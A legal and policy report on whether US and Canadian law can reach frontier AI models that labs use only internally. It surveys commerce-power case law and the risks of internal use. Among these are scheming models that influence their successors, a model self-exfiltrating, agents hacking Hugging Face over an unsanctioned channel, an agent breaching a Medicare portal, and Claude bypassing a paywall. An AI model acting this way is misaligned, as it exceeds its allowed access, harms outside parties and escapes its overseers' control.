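# Regulatory gaps for frontier AI that is used internally and never sold

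## Background: unsold models and laws built on commerce

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The companies that build these models use them internally before selling access, and may never sell some of them. AI laws mostly apply when a company sells or otherwise releases a model, or when the model is used "in commerce". Whether a law covers a model that stays inside the company is partly a question of drafting and partly a constitutional question. In a federal country such as the United States or Canada, the national legislature needs a constitutional source of power for each law it passes, and for business activity that source is usually a power over commerce.

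AI specialists are no longer the only people discussing the question. Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

### What counts as a frontier model

Legislators have tended to define frontier models by the computation used to train them, because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025, is the usual reference point. The law's text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations such as additions and multiplications.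 A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification.

This measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A better training method might produce the same abilities with less computation. California's legislature seems to have expected the number to become outdated, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change it, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

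The definition does not depend on whether a model is sold. A model crosses the 10^26 threshold during training, possibly months before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The statute also counts anyone who has started training such a model as a "frontier developer". Revenue matters only for a further category, the "large frontier developer", whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

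### Internal use, development and release

Internal use, which researchers more often call internal deployment, means running a model for real work only inside the organisation that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the widely used definition, which is making a system available for access or use exclusively for the organisation that developed it. The work could be any office task, including legal drafting and personnel matters. The use that worries people most is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, code, train and test new AI systems.

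Internal use is distinct from development and release. Engineers who spend three months training a model and then check its answers on a set of programming problems are doing development, because they are still building the tool and finding out whether it works. If they next have the model rewrite the software that prepares the company's training data, and the company keeps and relies on the result, that is internal use. Release happens when outsiders get the model, whether they pay for access or download it free. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, say that development becomes internal use when the system is operational and producing value for the organisation, even though nobody outside has access to it.

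In practice, the line between developing a model and deploying it is blurry. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during late-stage training, according to company documentation that Pistillo cites in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), so the model was in development and in use at the same time. Automated AI research blurs the line further, because the finished model's job is itself to develop another model. An official might not be able to identify a day on which deployment began. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can gradually come to depend on an experimental model without anyone deciding at a particular moment to deploy it.

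The line between internal use and release is also unclear, to a lesser extent, when outsiders get limited access. A lab may lend a model to a testing firm without releasing it in the ordinary sense. SB 53 expressly provides that giving a frontier model to a third party mainly for that party to develop or evaluate it is not deployment.

A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or may never release it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before its public release. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems, especially the strongest, to be used only internally. A law that imposes duties at release may never apply to a model the company does not intend to release. It will eventually apply to a model that is released later, though perhaps too late to affect what happened before then.

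AI companies speak of "deploying" a model internally, but under SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party. A model that a lab uses only internally is therefore not deployed under the statute. Stix and colleagues, however, reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European texts and found that most leave room to read "deploy" as meaning more than public or commercial release.

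### Why a federal legislature needs a listed power

Every federal statute must rest on at least one of the powers that the US Constitution lists for Congress, as the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Powers of Congress* (2016) explains. Most of these powers are in Article I, Section 8, including the powers to tax and spend, raise armies, and grant patents and copyrights. Most economic regulation rests on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States ..." (National Archives, *The Constitution of the United States*). Another clause lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, but that clause cannot support a law on its own.

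The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, whatever powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The states hold what lawyers call the police power, a general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court has treated it as a first principle that Congress has no such general power. Justia's *Federal Police Power*, part of an annotated edition of the Constitution, traces this principle through the cases.

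Suppose lawmakers want every AI lab to keep its server rooms locked. A state legislature can require this of labs in the state because unlocked server rooms are a hazard and states may regulate hazards. Congress needs to rely on a power listed in the Constitution. It could attach the rule to federal grants (the spending power) or apply it to servers on federal land (the power over federal property). To bind every private lab in the country, it would most likely use the Commerce Clause and explain how server-room locks relate to commerce among the states. Congress routinely relies on this kind of explanation. The Congressional Research Service names the clause as the source of many federal criminal laws and of some civil rights and environmental statutes, none of which look much like rules about buying and selling. Courts decide how far the explanation can extend.

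Canada divides power differently, through two exclusive lists in the Constitution Act, 1867, one for the federal Parliament and one for the provinces. In the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*, section 91(2) gives Parliament "The Regulation of Trade and Commerce". Section 92(13) gives each province "Property and Civil Rights in the Province", and section 92(16) adds "all Matters of a merely local or private Nature in the Province". "Civil rights" here refers to the private rights that people enforce against one another in court, such as rights under contracts or claims for injury, and has little to do with political liberties. Section 92(13) therefore covers most of ordinary business life.

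Canada's federal commerce power is narrower than the American one, although its wording is broader. Section 91(2) has no counterpart to "among the several States", so it could be read literally to let Parliament regulate any trade anywhere in the country. If every contract counted as trade, that reading would leave the provinces little power over property and civil rights. Courts therefore narrowed section 91(2) as early as 1881, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Trade and Commerce* (2019) recounts.

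Powers not assigned elsewhere go to the states in the United States but, at least formally, to Parliament in Canada. The opening words of section 91 let Parliament legislate for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on any matter that the Act does not assign exclusively to the provinces. A Canadian federal law must therefore fall under either an item on the federal list or those opening words. However, provincial power over "property and civil rights" is so broad that this residual federal power covers less than the wording suggests.

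US states and Canadian provinces don't need a commerce power to regulate what a lab does within their borders. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI. One limit on US states is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. This doctrine restricts a power that states already have, whereas Congress must first establish that it has the power to regulate.

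### Constitutional reach and statutory scope

An unsold model can fall outside a law for two unrelated reasons, which people who write about "gaps" often conflate. The legislature may lack the power to regulate the model (a limit of its constitutional reach), or it may have the power but have written a law whose wording doesn't cover the model (a limit of the law's statutory scope).

Legislators can fix a problem of scope by amending a definition, if they have the political will. Redrafting a law under the same federal power won't fix a problem of reach, so they must find another federal power or leave the matter to the states or provinces. The claim that "federal law can't touch internal models" could refer to either problem, and it may be true of one but not the other.

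The difference shows up in the wording of a single sentence. Here is an invented one:

*A developer that makes a frontier model available to customers in interstate or foreign commerce shall file a safety plan.*

The words "in interstate or foreign commerce" are a jurisdictional element, which limits the law to things connected with the kind of commerce that Congress may regulate. An agency must prove it like any other element of an offence. To fine a developer for filing no plan, the agency must prove that the model is a frontier model, that the developer made it available to customers, and that the developer did so in interstate or foreign commerce. If the agency can't prove the last point, the developer wins, however dangerous the model is. But the element also makes it much harder to argue that Congress exceeded its power by enacting the law, because every case the law covers has its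 own link to commerce.

The phrase "makes available to customers" also excludes in-house models. The drafters chose it, perhaps because they were thinking about consumers; the Constitution did not require it. If the phrase were changed to "uses", the sentence would cover any developer that "uses a frontier model in interstate or foreign commerce", and the dispute would be over whether running a model on the company's own research is a use *in commerce*. If the commerce words were also removed, the sentence would apply on its face to every frontier model that any developer in the country uses. Nobody could then dispute the scope, and a developer that objected would have to argue that Congress lacked the power.

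*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, defines a foundation model as an AI model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Whether this definition covers an unsold model depends largely on the words "or used".

Constitutional limits explain only part of the commercial language in AI law. Kwon and Casper trace much of it to habits that legislators inherited from product regulation, where a manufacturer develops a product and then sells it, the danger comes from customers using it, and duties therefore begin when it enters the market. SB 53 supports their reading. California's legislature does not need a listed power, such as a power over commerce, to pass a law, and the statute's definitions do not mention interstate commerce. The legislature still chose to tie public transparency reports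 to the moment a developer makes a model available to a third party, and it addressed internal use through separate duties.

### Three laboratories and one incident

Whether a law covers "internal use" depends a good deal on whose use it is, as three hypothetical labs illustrate. Each could be in a US state or a Canadian province, and each has a model trained with well over 10^26 operations that it has never released.

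Lab A is a large company that sells AI models to customers across state and national borders but keeps its strongest model for internal use. Staff use that model to write code, run experiments and help design the next generation of models, some of which the company will eventually sell. The strongest model is therefore part of a commercial business even though it is not sold. Of the three labs, Lab A is the closest to the leading AI companies of 2026.

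Lab B has investors but no product, and it has never earned any revenue. It says it will not sell anything until it has built a far more capable system, and perhaps not even then. It trains and runs its model in one state or province, and the model's work stays there. It presumably buys chips and electricity, and it hires people. The example deliberately gives Lab B no revenue because some laws, including SB 53, classify developers by how much they earn.

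Lab C is a non-profit institute or a university. Donations or research grants pay for its computing, and its researchers study the model and use it in their own work without planning to profit. Few universities could afford a training run of this size today, so Lab C is the least realistic of the three. It is still a useful test because it removes the profit motive as well as the sale, and lawyers disagree about how much either matters to the meaning of "commerce".

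The final incident could happen at any of these labs. An internal model working on a routine engineering task gets around the lab's network restrictions and starts running commands on computers that belong to a company in another state, province or country. Nobody sold the model or gave it to anyone, and the lab's staff learn what happened from the logs. Such an event is no longer far-fetched. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that an AI-driven cybersecurity incident arose during an evaluation at OpenAI that month. The outside access matters legally because it creates a cross-border connection, and a lab such as Lab B may have had very little connection of that kind before. But the connection appears only after the model has got out, and a rule intended to prevent the escape would have to bind the lab before then.

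## What labs do with unreleased models, and what can go wrong

The system a lab uses internally often differs from the one it sells, even when both run on the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that encode what a model has learned). Stix and colleagues group the differences by the system's safeguards and permissions, who can access it, and what work the company gives it.

A company that sells access to a model must assume some customers are malicious, so it trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds filters to catch others. These protections are less necessary when the users are staff, and some would hinder their work. According to the 2026 blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic has begun trying to block customers from using its models for frontier AI research. Inside a lab, that research is one of the main uses of the strongest model.

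Internal AI agents may also need broader permissions than customers' agents. An AI agent is a model that works through software tools over many steps with little supervision. A customer's agent can usually change only what the customer lets it touch. An internal agent may need access to the lab's own code, its computing cluster and the training run of the next model, because it can't do much research without them. A bug that delays a customer by an afternoon could end up in the next model's training data if it happens inside the lab.

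In April 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on whether companies ran internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails. Outsiders know somewhat more now, mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, work on their premises in 2026.

### Automated AI research

Building a frontier model takes both engineering and research, in the division that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training, while researchers decide what to try. AI took over engineering work first, but it has begun to do some of the rest. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. (Post-training follows the main training run and shapes how a model behaves.)

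In Stix and colleagues' account of the feedback loop, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job is worth more to the company than one that can do most other jobs. The lab uses its best model for research, gets a better model sooner, and then uses that model for the next round of research. A rival without an equally good internal model falls further behind each time, which is why Stix and colleagues speak of a "winner takes all" dynamic.

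The loop also gives the leading lab a reason not to sell its models. Customers can include competitors, who would use the model to speed up their own research. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to cut back external deployment for competitive gain, and they worry that a very fast version of the loop, an "intelligence explosion", could happen inside a company without outsiders noticing. Lab A would still release a product from time to time, while Lab B could go through several generations of models without releasing one.

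The speed of the loop depends on what research needs besides researchers. Experiments use computing power, which extra AI researchers don't supply, and good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

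Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so if computing is fixed, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that very roughly ten times the labour is needed, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that overall progress doubles once labour moves about five times faster. On either estimate, a lab's researchers can become several times more productive while its models improve only somewhat faster.

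#### What the measurements found

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget, 2026). The estimate builds on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings. The result describes who does the work but gives little indication of how much faster the work goes.

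METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much the company's AI development has sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They mainly used a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

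Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal capability index that the lab tracked had risen steadily. But on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

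Researchers outside the labs have tested whether agents can do research on their own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that most such tests use narrow tasks with easily checked results, and that agents now make progress on many of them. Its researchers instead gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and a large computing budget. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

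Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. A lab can give AI a quarter of its research work, most of it engineering, and still depend on people for new ideas. METR found something similar at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. That may be changing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

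The disagreement between METR and Google DeepMind is harder to explain away, because both looked at an index of capability over time and found that progress accelerated at one lab but stayed steady at the other. The labs may differ in how well they use AI, but some of the gap could come from how capability was measured. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR said this lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

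Kavukcuoglu's remark may not contradict the October finding either. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab's progress could follow a straight line because AI help is offsetting what would otherwise be a slowdown.

#### Who can see the evidence

The best evidence about the acceleration of AI R&D is inside the labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. METR could not publish a majority of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying the information could help other developers go faster.

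Companies can also state their findings more firmly in public reports than in confidential ones. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the confidential version and allowed that the pace might already have more than doubled. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

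Staff surveys are a poor substitute for this kind of access. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people answering such questions tend to be poorly calibrated. An official who wants to know whether the loop is speeding up would need the lab's own records while the models are still unreleased.

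### Loss of control inside the lab

A lab loses control of a model when its staff can no longer direct or stop it. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In their scenario, training produces a scheming model, and the lab fails to detect the scheming in testing. The lab then assigns the model to AI research, perhaps including safety research. The model now has a legitimate reason to use code, computing power and its successor's training run, so it can gather resources or influence the successor without appearing to break in.

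*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a model that builds its successor largely determines the successor's goals, so checks that begin only when the successor is ready for release may come too late.

Nobody has shown that today's models pose this danger at full strength. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. However, in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

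#### Incidents in 2026

A model can get past a lab's limits without scheming, simply by pursuing an assigned task too hard, and the best-documented incident of 2026 looks more like that. During an evaluation at OpenAI, agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while trying to do well on their task, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

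The events under investigation ran from 26 June to 13 July. Tech Policy Press included the incident in its roundup for July, so the public knew of it fairly soon. More detail came in the last week of August, when OpenAI published its technical report. Wijk and colleagues published theirs on 26 August, after six days at the company.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislators write incident-reporting duties to prevent this sort of delay.

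In a smaller case at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall during an internal statistics project to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia, without anyone asking it to. Anthropic says Claude did not access any voter registration system or individual voter's records.

These incidents may not all have involved unreleased models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to "trusted partners" on 26 June (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). By 9 July, the GPT-5.6 family was being described as the company's latest flagship (Willison, 2026, *GPT-5.6*). If Sol was among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some outsiders already had access to it, and a wider launch came before the period under investigation ended. "An OpenAI agent" and "Claude" could likewise refer to released or unreleased versions.

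The distinction affects how a law would apply, because a developer may already have legal duties for a released model even when the harm comes from the developer's own use of it.

### Theft of model weights

An intruder or dishonest employee who copies a model's weights from the servers that hold them can run the model on other computers, without any filters the lab had placed around it. The thief can then retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which takes far less computing than the original training.

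None of this requires the lab to have sold anything. The weights exist once the model is trained, and a company that sells access over the internet normally keeps them on its own servers too. Lab B's weights could therefore be as attractive to a foreign intelligence service as Lab A's, and Lab B might have less money for security. Theft can also undo a decision not to release a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions thieves releasing the model publicly, as well as a model escaping by copying itself to outside computers.

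Ordinary criminal law applies to someone who steals a model's weights. The harder problem for a regulator is whether it can make the lab secure them before a theft, when no stolen copy has crossed a border.

### Misuse by staff or owners

An employee with access to a model that rarely refuses requests can ask it for things that no customer would get, such as help breaking into a rival's network. Colleagues might notice this or find it in the logs. Those checks work less well when few people have access and agents do work that a larger team used to do, because fewer people are in a position to object.

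Owners and executives could do more damage because they can also decide what the lab trains. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a model that serves one person or a small group and then automates the lab's research. The models it builds may have the same loyalty, and the company may later deploy them across the economy or in government. Stix and colleagues describe a broader version, in which a company builds up power undetected, which disrupts democratic institutions either gradually or all at once. Both scenarios require models much stronger than today's. A law that applies only when a model is sold could miss this conduct entirely, because the people misusing the model own it or work for its owner.

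Stix and colleagues recommend written rules on which employees may use the strongest internal systems and for what, with tiered access and possibly security clearances. A non-profit such as Lab C needs these rules too. It has no shareholders, but one of its researchers could misuse its model in much the same way as a researcher at a for-profit lab.

### Use on private user data

A company with customers holds many of their messages and files, including medical questions, contracts and unpublished code. It could give this material to an internal model to find faults in its products or prepare training data. An employee or another agent might then use the model to look up a particular person. Training on the material could also lead a later model to repeat parts of it to strangers, and an agent with network access could send it outside the company. Customers would be unlikely to notice because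 they never use the internal model.

Exposure varies a lot between labs. Lab A has the most data of this kind, and the data came from customers of its other products, so the harm has a clear commercial origin even though the model is unsold. Lab B has no users but may hold personal information collected for training, and Lab C may hold research records. The Medicare breach was a different kind of privacy problem, in which an agent got into data that the lab had never held.

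### Whether delaying release makes internal risks worse

As a safety measure, labs commonly test a finished model and delay its release until it passes. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the delay can backfire if the lab keeps using the model internally. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public about four months later. During such a delay, a lab can use the model to build the next one, which widens the gap between what the lab has and what everyone else has seen.

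The post objects to that gap because it gives society less time to understand and react to new capabilities, and because it concentrates power. It also prevents outside researchers from studying the strongest models or using them for safety work, and defenders from using them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Giving a small group of partners early access helps, but probably misses most of the benefits of full release, according to the post.

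However, a public model can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and the author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release also lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, which the author describes as plausibly the biggest downside. Delaying release might also be a useful first step towards slowing internal use. The author still leans towards release for current models, but is "far from confident" that policies which delay it do more harm than good.

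The argument is strongest for a company like Lab A, which would otherwise release the model and which continues its research during the delay. It is weaker when the lab also slows its internal work, as in a voluntary pause, and it doesn't apply much to Lab B, which has no release to bring forward.

A law that requires disclosure before release could delay the public version of a model while the internal version stays in use. The post lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the measures that could delay release, because both require large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model. For models close to automating AI research, the post favors releasing them before using them for internal research.

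## How far Congress's commerce power reaches things that are never sold

A federal rule against most of these dangers would have to bind a lab that has sold nothing, or that sells other models but not the dangerous one. Courts have dealt with rules like this since at least 1942, when the Supreme Court upheld a penalty on a farmer for growing wheat that he might never have sold. Congress has won most similar cases since then but lost a few, and those losses matter most for Labs B and C.

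### The three categories

Courts sort federal commerce laws into the three categories listed in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, meaning the routes that goods and people travel. It may regulate and protect the instrumentalities of that commerce, such as trains and aircraft, and the persons or things moving in it. It may also regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

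A lab that sends a copy of its model from California to a data centre in Texas uses a channel of interstate commerce, so Congress could set conditions on the transfer even though nobody is buying anything. A federal rule for a lab that trains and runs its model in one state would usually have to rely on the third category of the commerce power, the substantial effects test.

The test is easier for Congress to meet than it sounds. Courts add up the effects of everyone who does the same kind of thing, so one person's contribution can be tiny. Judges also ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking the combined effect is substantial, rather than deciding that question themselves.

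### Wheat and marijuana

Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a farm in Ohio and grew some winter wheat. He usually sold part of the crop, fed part to his animals, made some into flour for the household and kept the rest as seed. For 1941, the federal government allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat, but he sowed 23. The extra 11.9 acres produced 239 bushels, and he owed a penalty of 49 cents on each, or $117.11 in total.

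*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) arose from a federal effort to keep the price of wheat up by limiting the supply. Filburn, a farmer, argued that Congress had no power over wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that Congress may regulate a local activity, even one that isn't commerce, if it has a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce.

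Justice Jackson's opinion gives two ways unsold wheat affects the market. If prices rise, farmers may sell wheat they have stored and push prices down again. And even if a farmer never sells his wheat, he can use it instead of buying wheat from others, which reduces demand. Filburn's own effect on demand was trivial, but the amount of wheat farmers used at home varied by more than 20% of average national production.

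Filburn owed the penalty once he threshed the wheat, whether or not he sold any. He would have owed nothing if he had cut the crop for hay. Congress had attached the duty to the moment when the crop became usable grain, and a law could similarly attach duties to an AI model when its training ends.

Sixty-three years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to marijuana. California allowed patients to use the drug on a doctor's recommendation, but the federal Controlled Substances Act banned it. Diane Monson grew her own, and federal agents destroyed all six of her plants. Angel Raich relied on two caregivers who grew marijuana locally and gave it to her for free. The two women argued that Congress could not regulate marijuana that was never sold and never left California.

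They lost at the Supreme Court in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Justice Stevens, writing for five justices, found the case strikingly similar to Filburn's. Marijuana is a fungible commodity (one batch can replace another) with a large, illegal interstate market. Officers can't easily tell local marijuana from marijuana grown elsewhere, and some of what people grow for themselves will end up on the market. Congress could therefore rationally believe that exempting home-grown marijuana would leave a "gaping hole" in the Act.

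The majority also defined economic activity broadly. It used a dictionary definition of economics, "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities", which covers growing a plant for personal use. It treated the women as asking for an exemption from a valid general law. When Congress has power over a whole class of activities, courts won't exempt individual cases just because they are trivial.

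#### Scalia's separate route

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but gave a different account of the power. He reasoned that activities that merely affect interstate commerce are not part of it, so Congress's authority over them comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause as well as the Commerce Clause. On this view, Congress may regulate local activity that is not economic and has no substantial effect on commerce if it needs to do so to make a regulation of interstate commerce effective.

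Under the majority's approach, the government would defend regulation of an unsold AI model by trying to show that building or running the model is economic activity. Under Scalia's, the government could lose that point and still win if Congress was regulating the interstate market in AI and exempting internal models would undermine that regulation. Scalia's approach therefore depends on a wider federal scheme and would do little to support a statute that covered only internal models.

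Justice O'Connor objected in dissent that this sort of reasoning gives Congress an incentive to legislate broadly. She seems right about the incentive. A lawyer drafting a federal AI law after *Raich* would put the duties for internal models in the same statute as the duties for models on sale.

### Where Congress has lost

In March 1992, a high school senior in San Antonio carried a concealed handgun into his school. Prosecutors charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a federal crime to knowingly possess a gun in a school zone. The Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Lopez* that the Act exceeded Congress's commerce power. According to Teaching American History's *US v. Lopez*, the Court had not struck down a significant federal law on this ground in more than fifty years.

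The government had argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which is expensive and discourages travel, and that they disrupt lessons, which eventually makes the workforce less productive. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that on this reasoning Congress could regulate anything that might lead to crime, as well as marriage, divorce and child custody, because they also affect productivity. The majority refused to "pile inference upon inference" in a way that would turn the commerce power into a general police power.

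The Act had other weaknesses. Possessing a gun near a school was not economic activity, and the ban was not an essential part of a larger economic regulation. The statute had no jurisdictional element, so prosecutors did not have to connect the particular gun to interstate commerce. Congress had also made no findings about how gun possession near schools affected commerce. It normally doesn't have to, but the Supreme Court said that findings would have helped where the effect was not "visible to the naked eye". Congress added a jurisdictional element when it re-enacted the ban in 1996.

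In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers, even though Congress had found that such violence harms interstate commerce. The Court later explained in *Raich* that it did so because the law, like the gun ban, did not regulate economic activity. Showing that conduct costs the economy a lot of money therefore may not be enough to let Congress regulate it under the commerce power if the conduct itself isn't economic.

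The third loss, *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), concerned inactivity. The Affordable Care Act required most people to have health insurance, and five justices concluded that the commerce power could not support this requirement, though the Court upheld it as a tax. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the power to regulate commerce requires existing commerce, so Congress could not use it to make people start buying a product. He also rejected the argument that the requirement was necessary to the Act's other insurance reforms, which suggests that Scalia's reasoning has limits even within a comprehensive scheme.

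*NFIB* probably matters least for frontier labs. A lab that trains a model is already engaged in an activity, and a duty to test the model or pay for an outside audit regulates how it carries out that activity. The case would matter more if Congress ordered Lab B to sell its model to the public, for example because Congress thought secrecy was dangerous. Lab B could then argue that Congress was forcing it into a market it had chosen not to enter.

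### The closest analogues to an unsold model

#### Home-made machine guns

Robert Stewart sold rifle parts kits in Arizona. Federal agents searched his home and found five machine guns he had made. A jury convicted him under the federal ban on possessing machine guns, but in 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned those convictions in *United States v. Stewart*. Some of the parts had crossed state lines, but the guns had not, because they didn't exist until Stewart built them. The court also thought that possessing them was no more economic than possessing a gun near a school.

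The Supreme Court sent the case back after *Raich*, and in 2006 the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result. It held that Congress, which regulates firearms in detail, could rationally conclude that home-made machine guns might enter the interstate market. The court no longer needed evidence that Stewart's own guns would do so.

An AI model resembles Stewart's guns because the developer buys parts from elsewhere, in this case chips, and makes something new from them. The first *Stewart* decision would have given Lab B a good argument that buying chips across state lines does not put the resulting model into commerce. The second decision makes that argument much weaker, at least if Congress regulates AI models generally. The argument keeps some force because the second decision relied on an existing scheme of firearms law that has no full equivalent for AI.

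#### Species that live in one state

The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" a protected animal, which includes killing or harming it. In *GDF Realty v. Norton* (2003), landowners wanted to develop land near Austin, Texas, where caves contained six protected species of small invertebrates. The species lived only in that part of Texas, and there was no market for them. The Fifth Circuit still upheld the restriction. It added together harm to all endangered species and treated the protection of each one as an essential part of a larger scheme with economic effects.

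The Fifth Circuit looked at the activity Congress had regulated, which was harming the animals, rather than the landowners' commercial reasons for doing it. If those reasons counted, almost any federal rule would be valid whenever it applied to a business.

People for the Ethical Treatment of Property Owners (PETPO) brought a similar challenge over the Utah prairie dog, which lives only in Utah. PETPO won in the trial court in 2014, but the Tenth Circuit reversed in 2017, in *PETPO v. US Fish and Wildlife Service*. About two-thirds of the species the Act protects live in a single state, so exempting them all would have removed most of its coverage. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, which left both appeal rulings in place.

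These cases help the government because a cave insect is much further from commerce than an AI model is. But they depend heavily on the larger regulatory scheme, and given the Fifth Circuit's caution, it isn't enough for the government to show that Lab B is a company with investors. It has to show that the regulated activity, such as training a model or using it for research, is economic or necessary to a wider regulation.

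#### Home distilling

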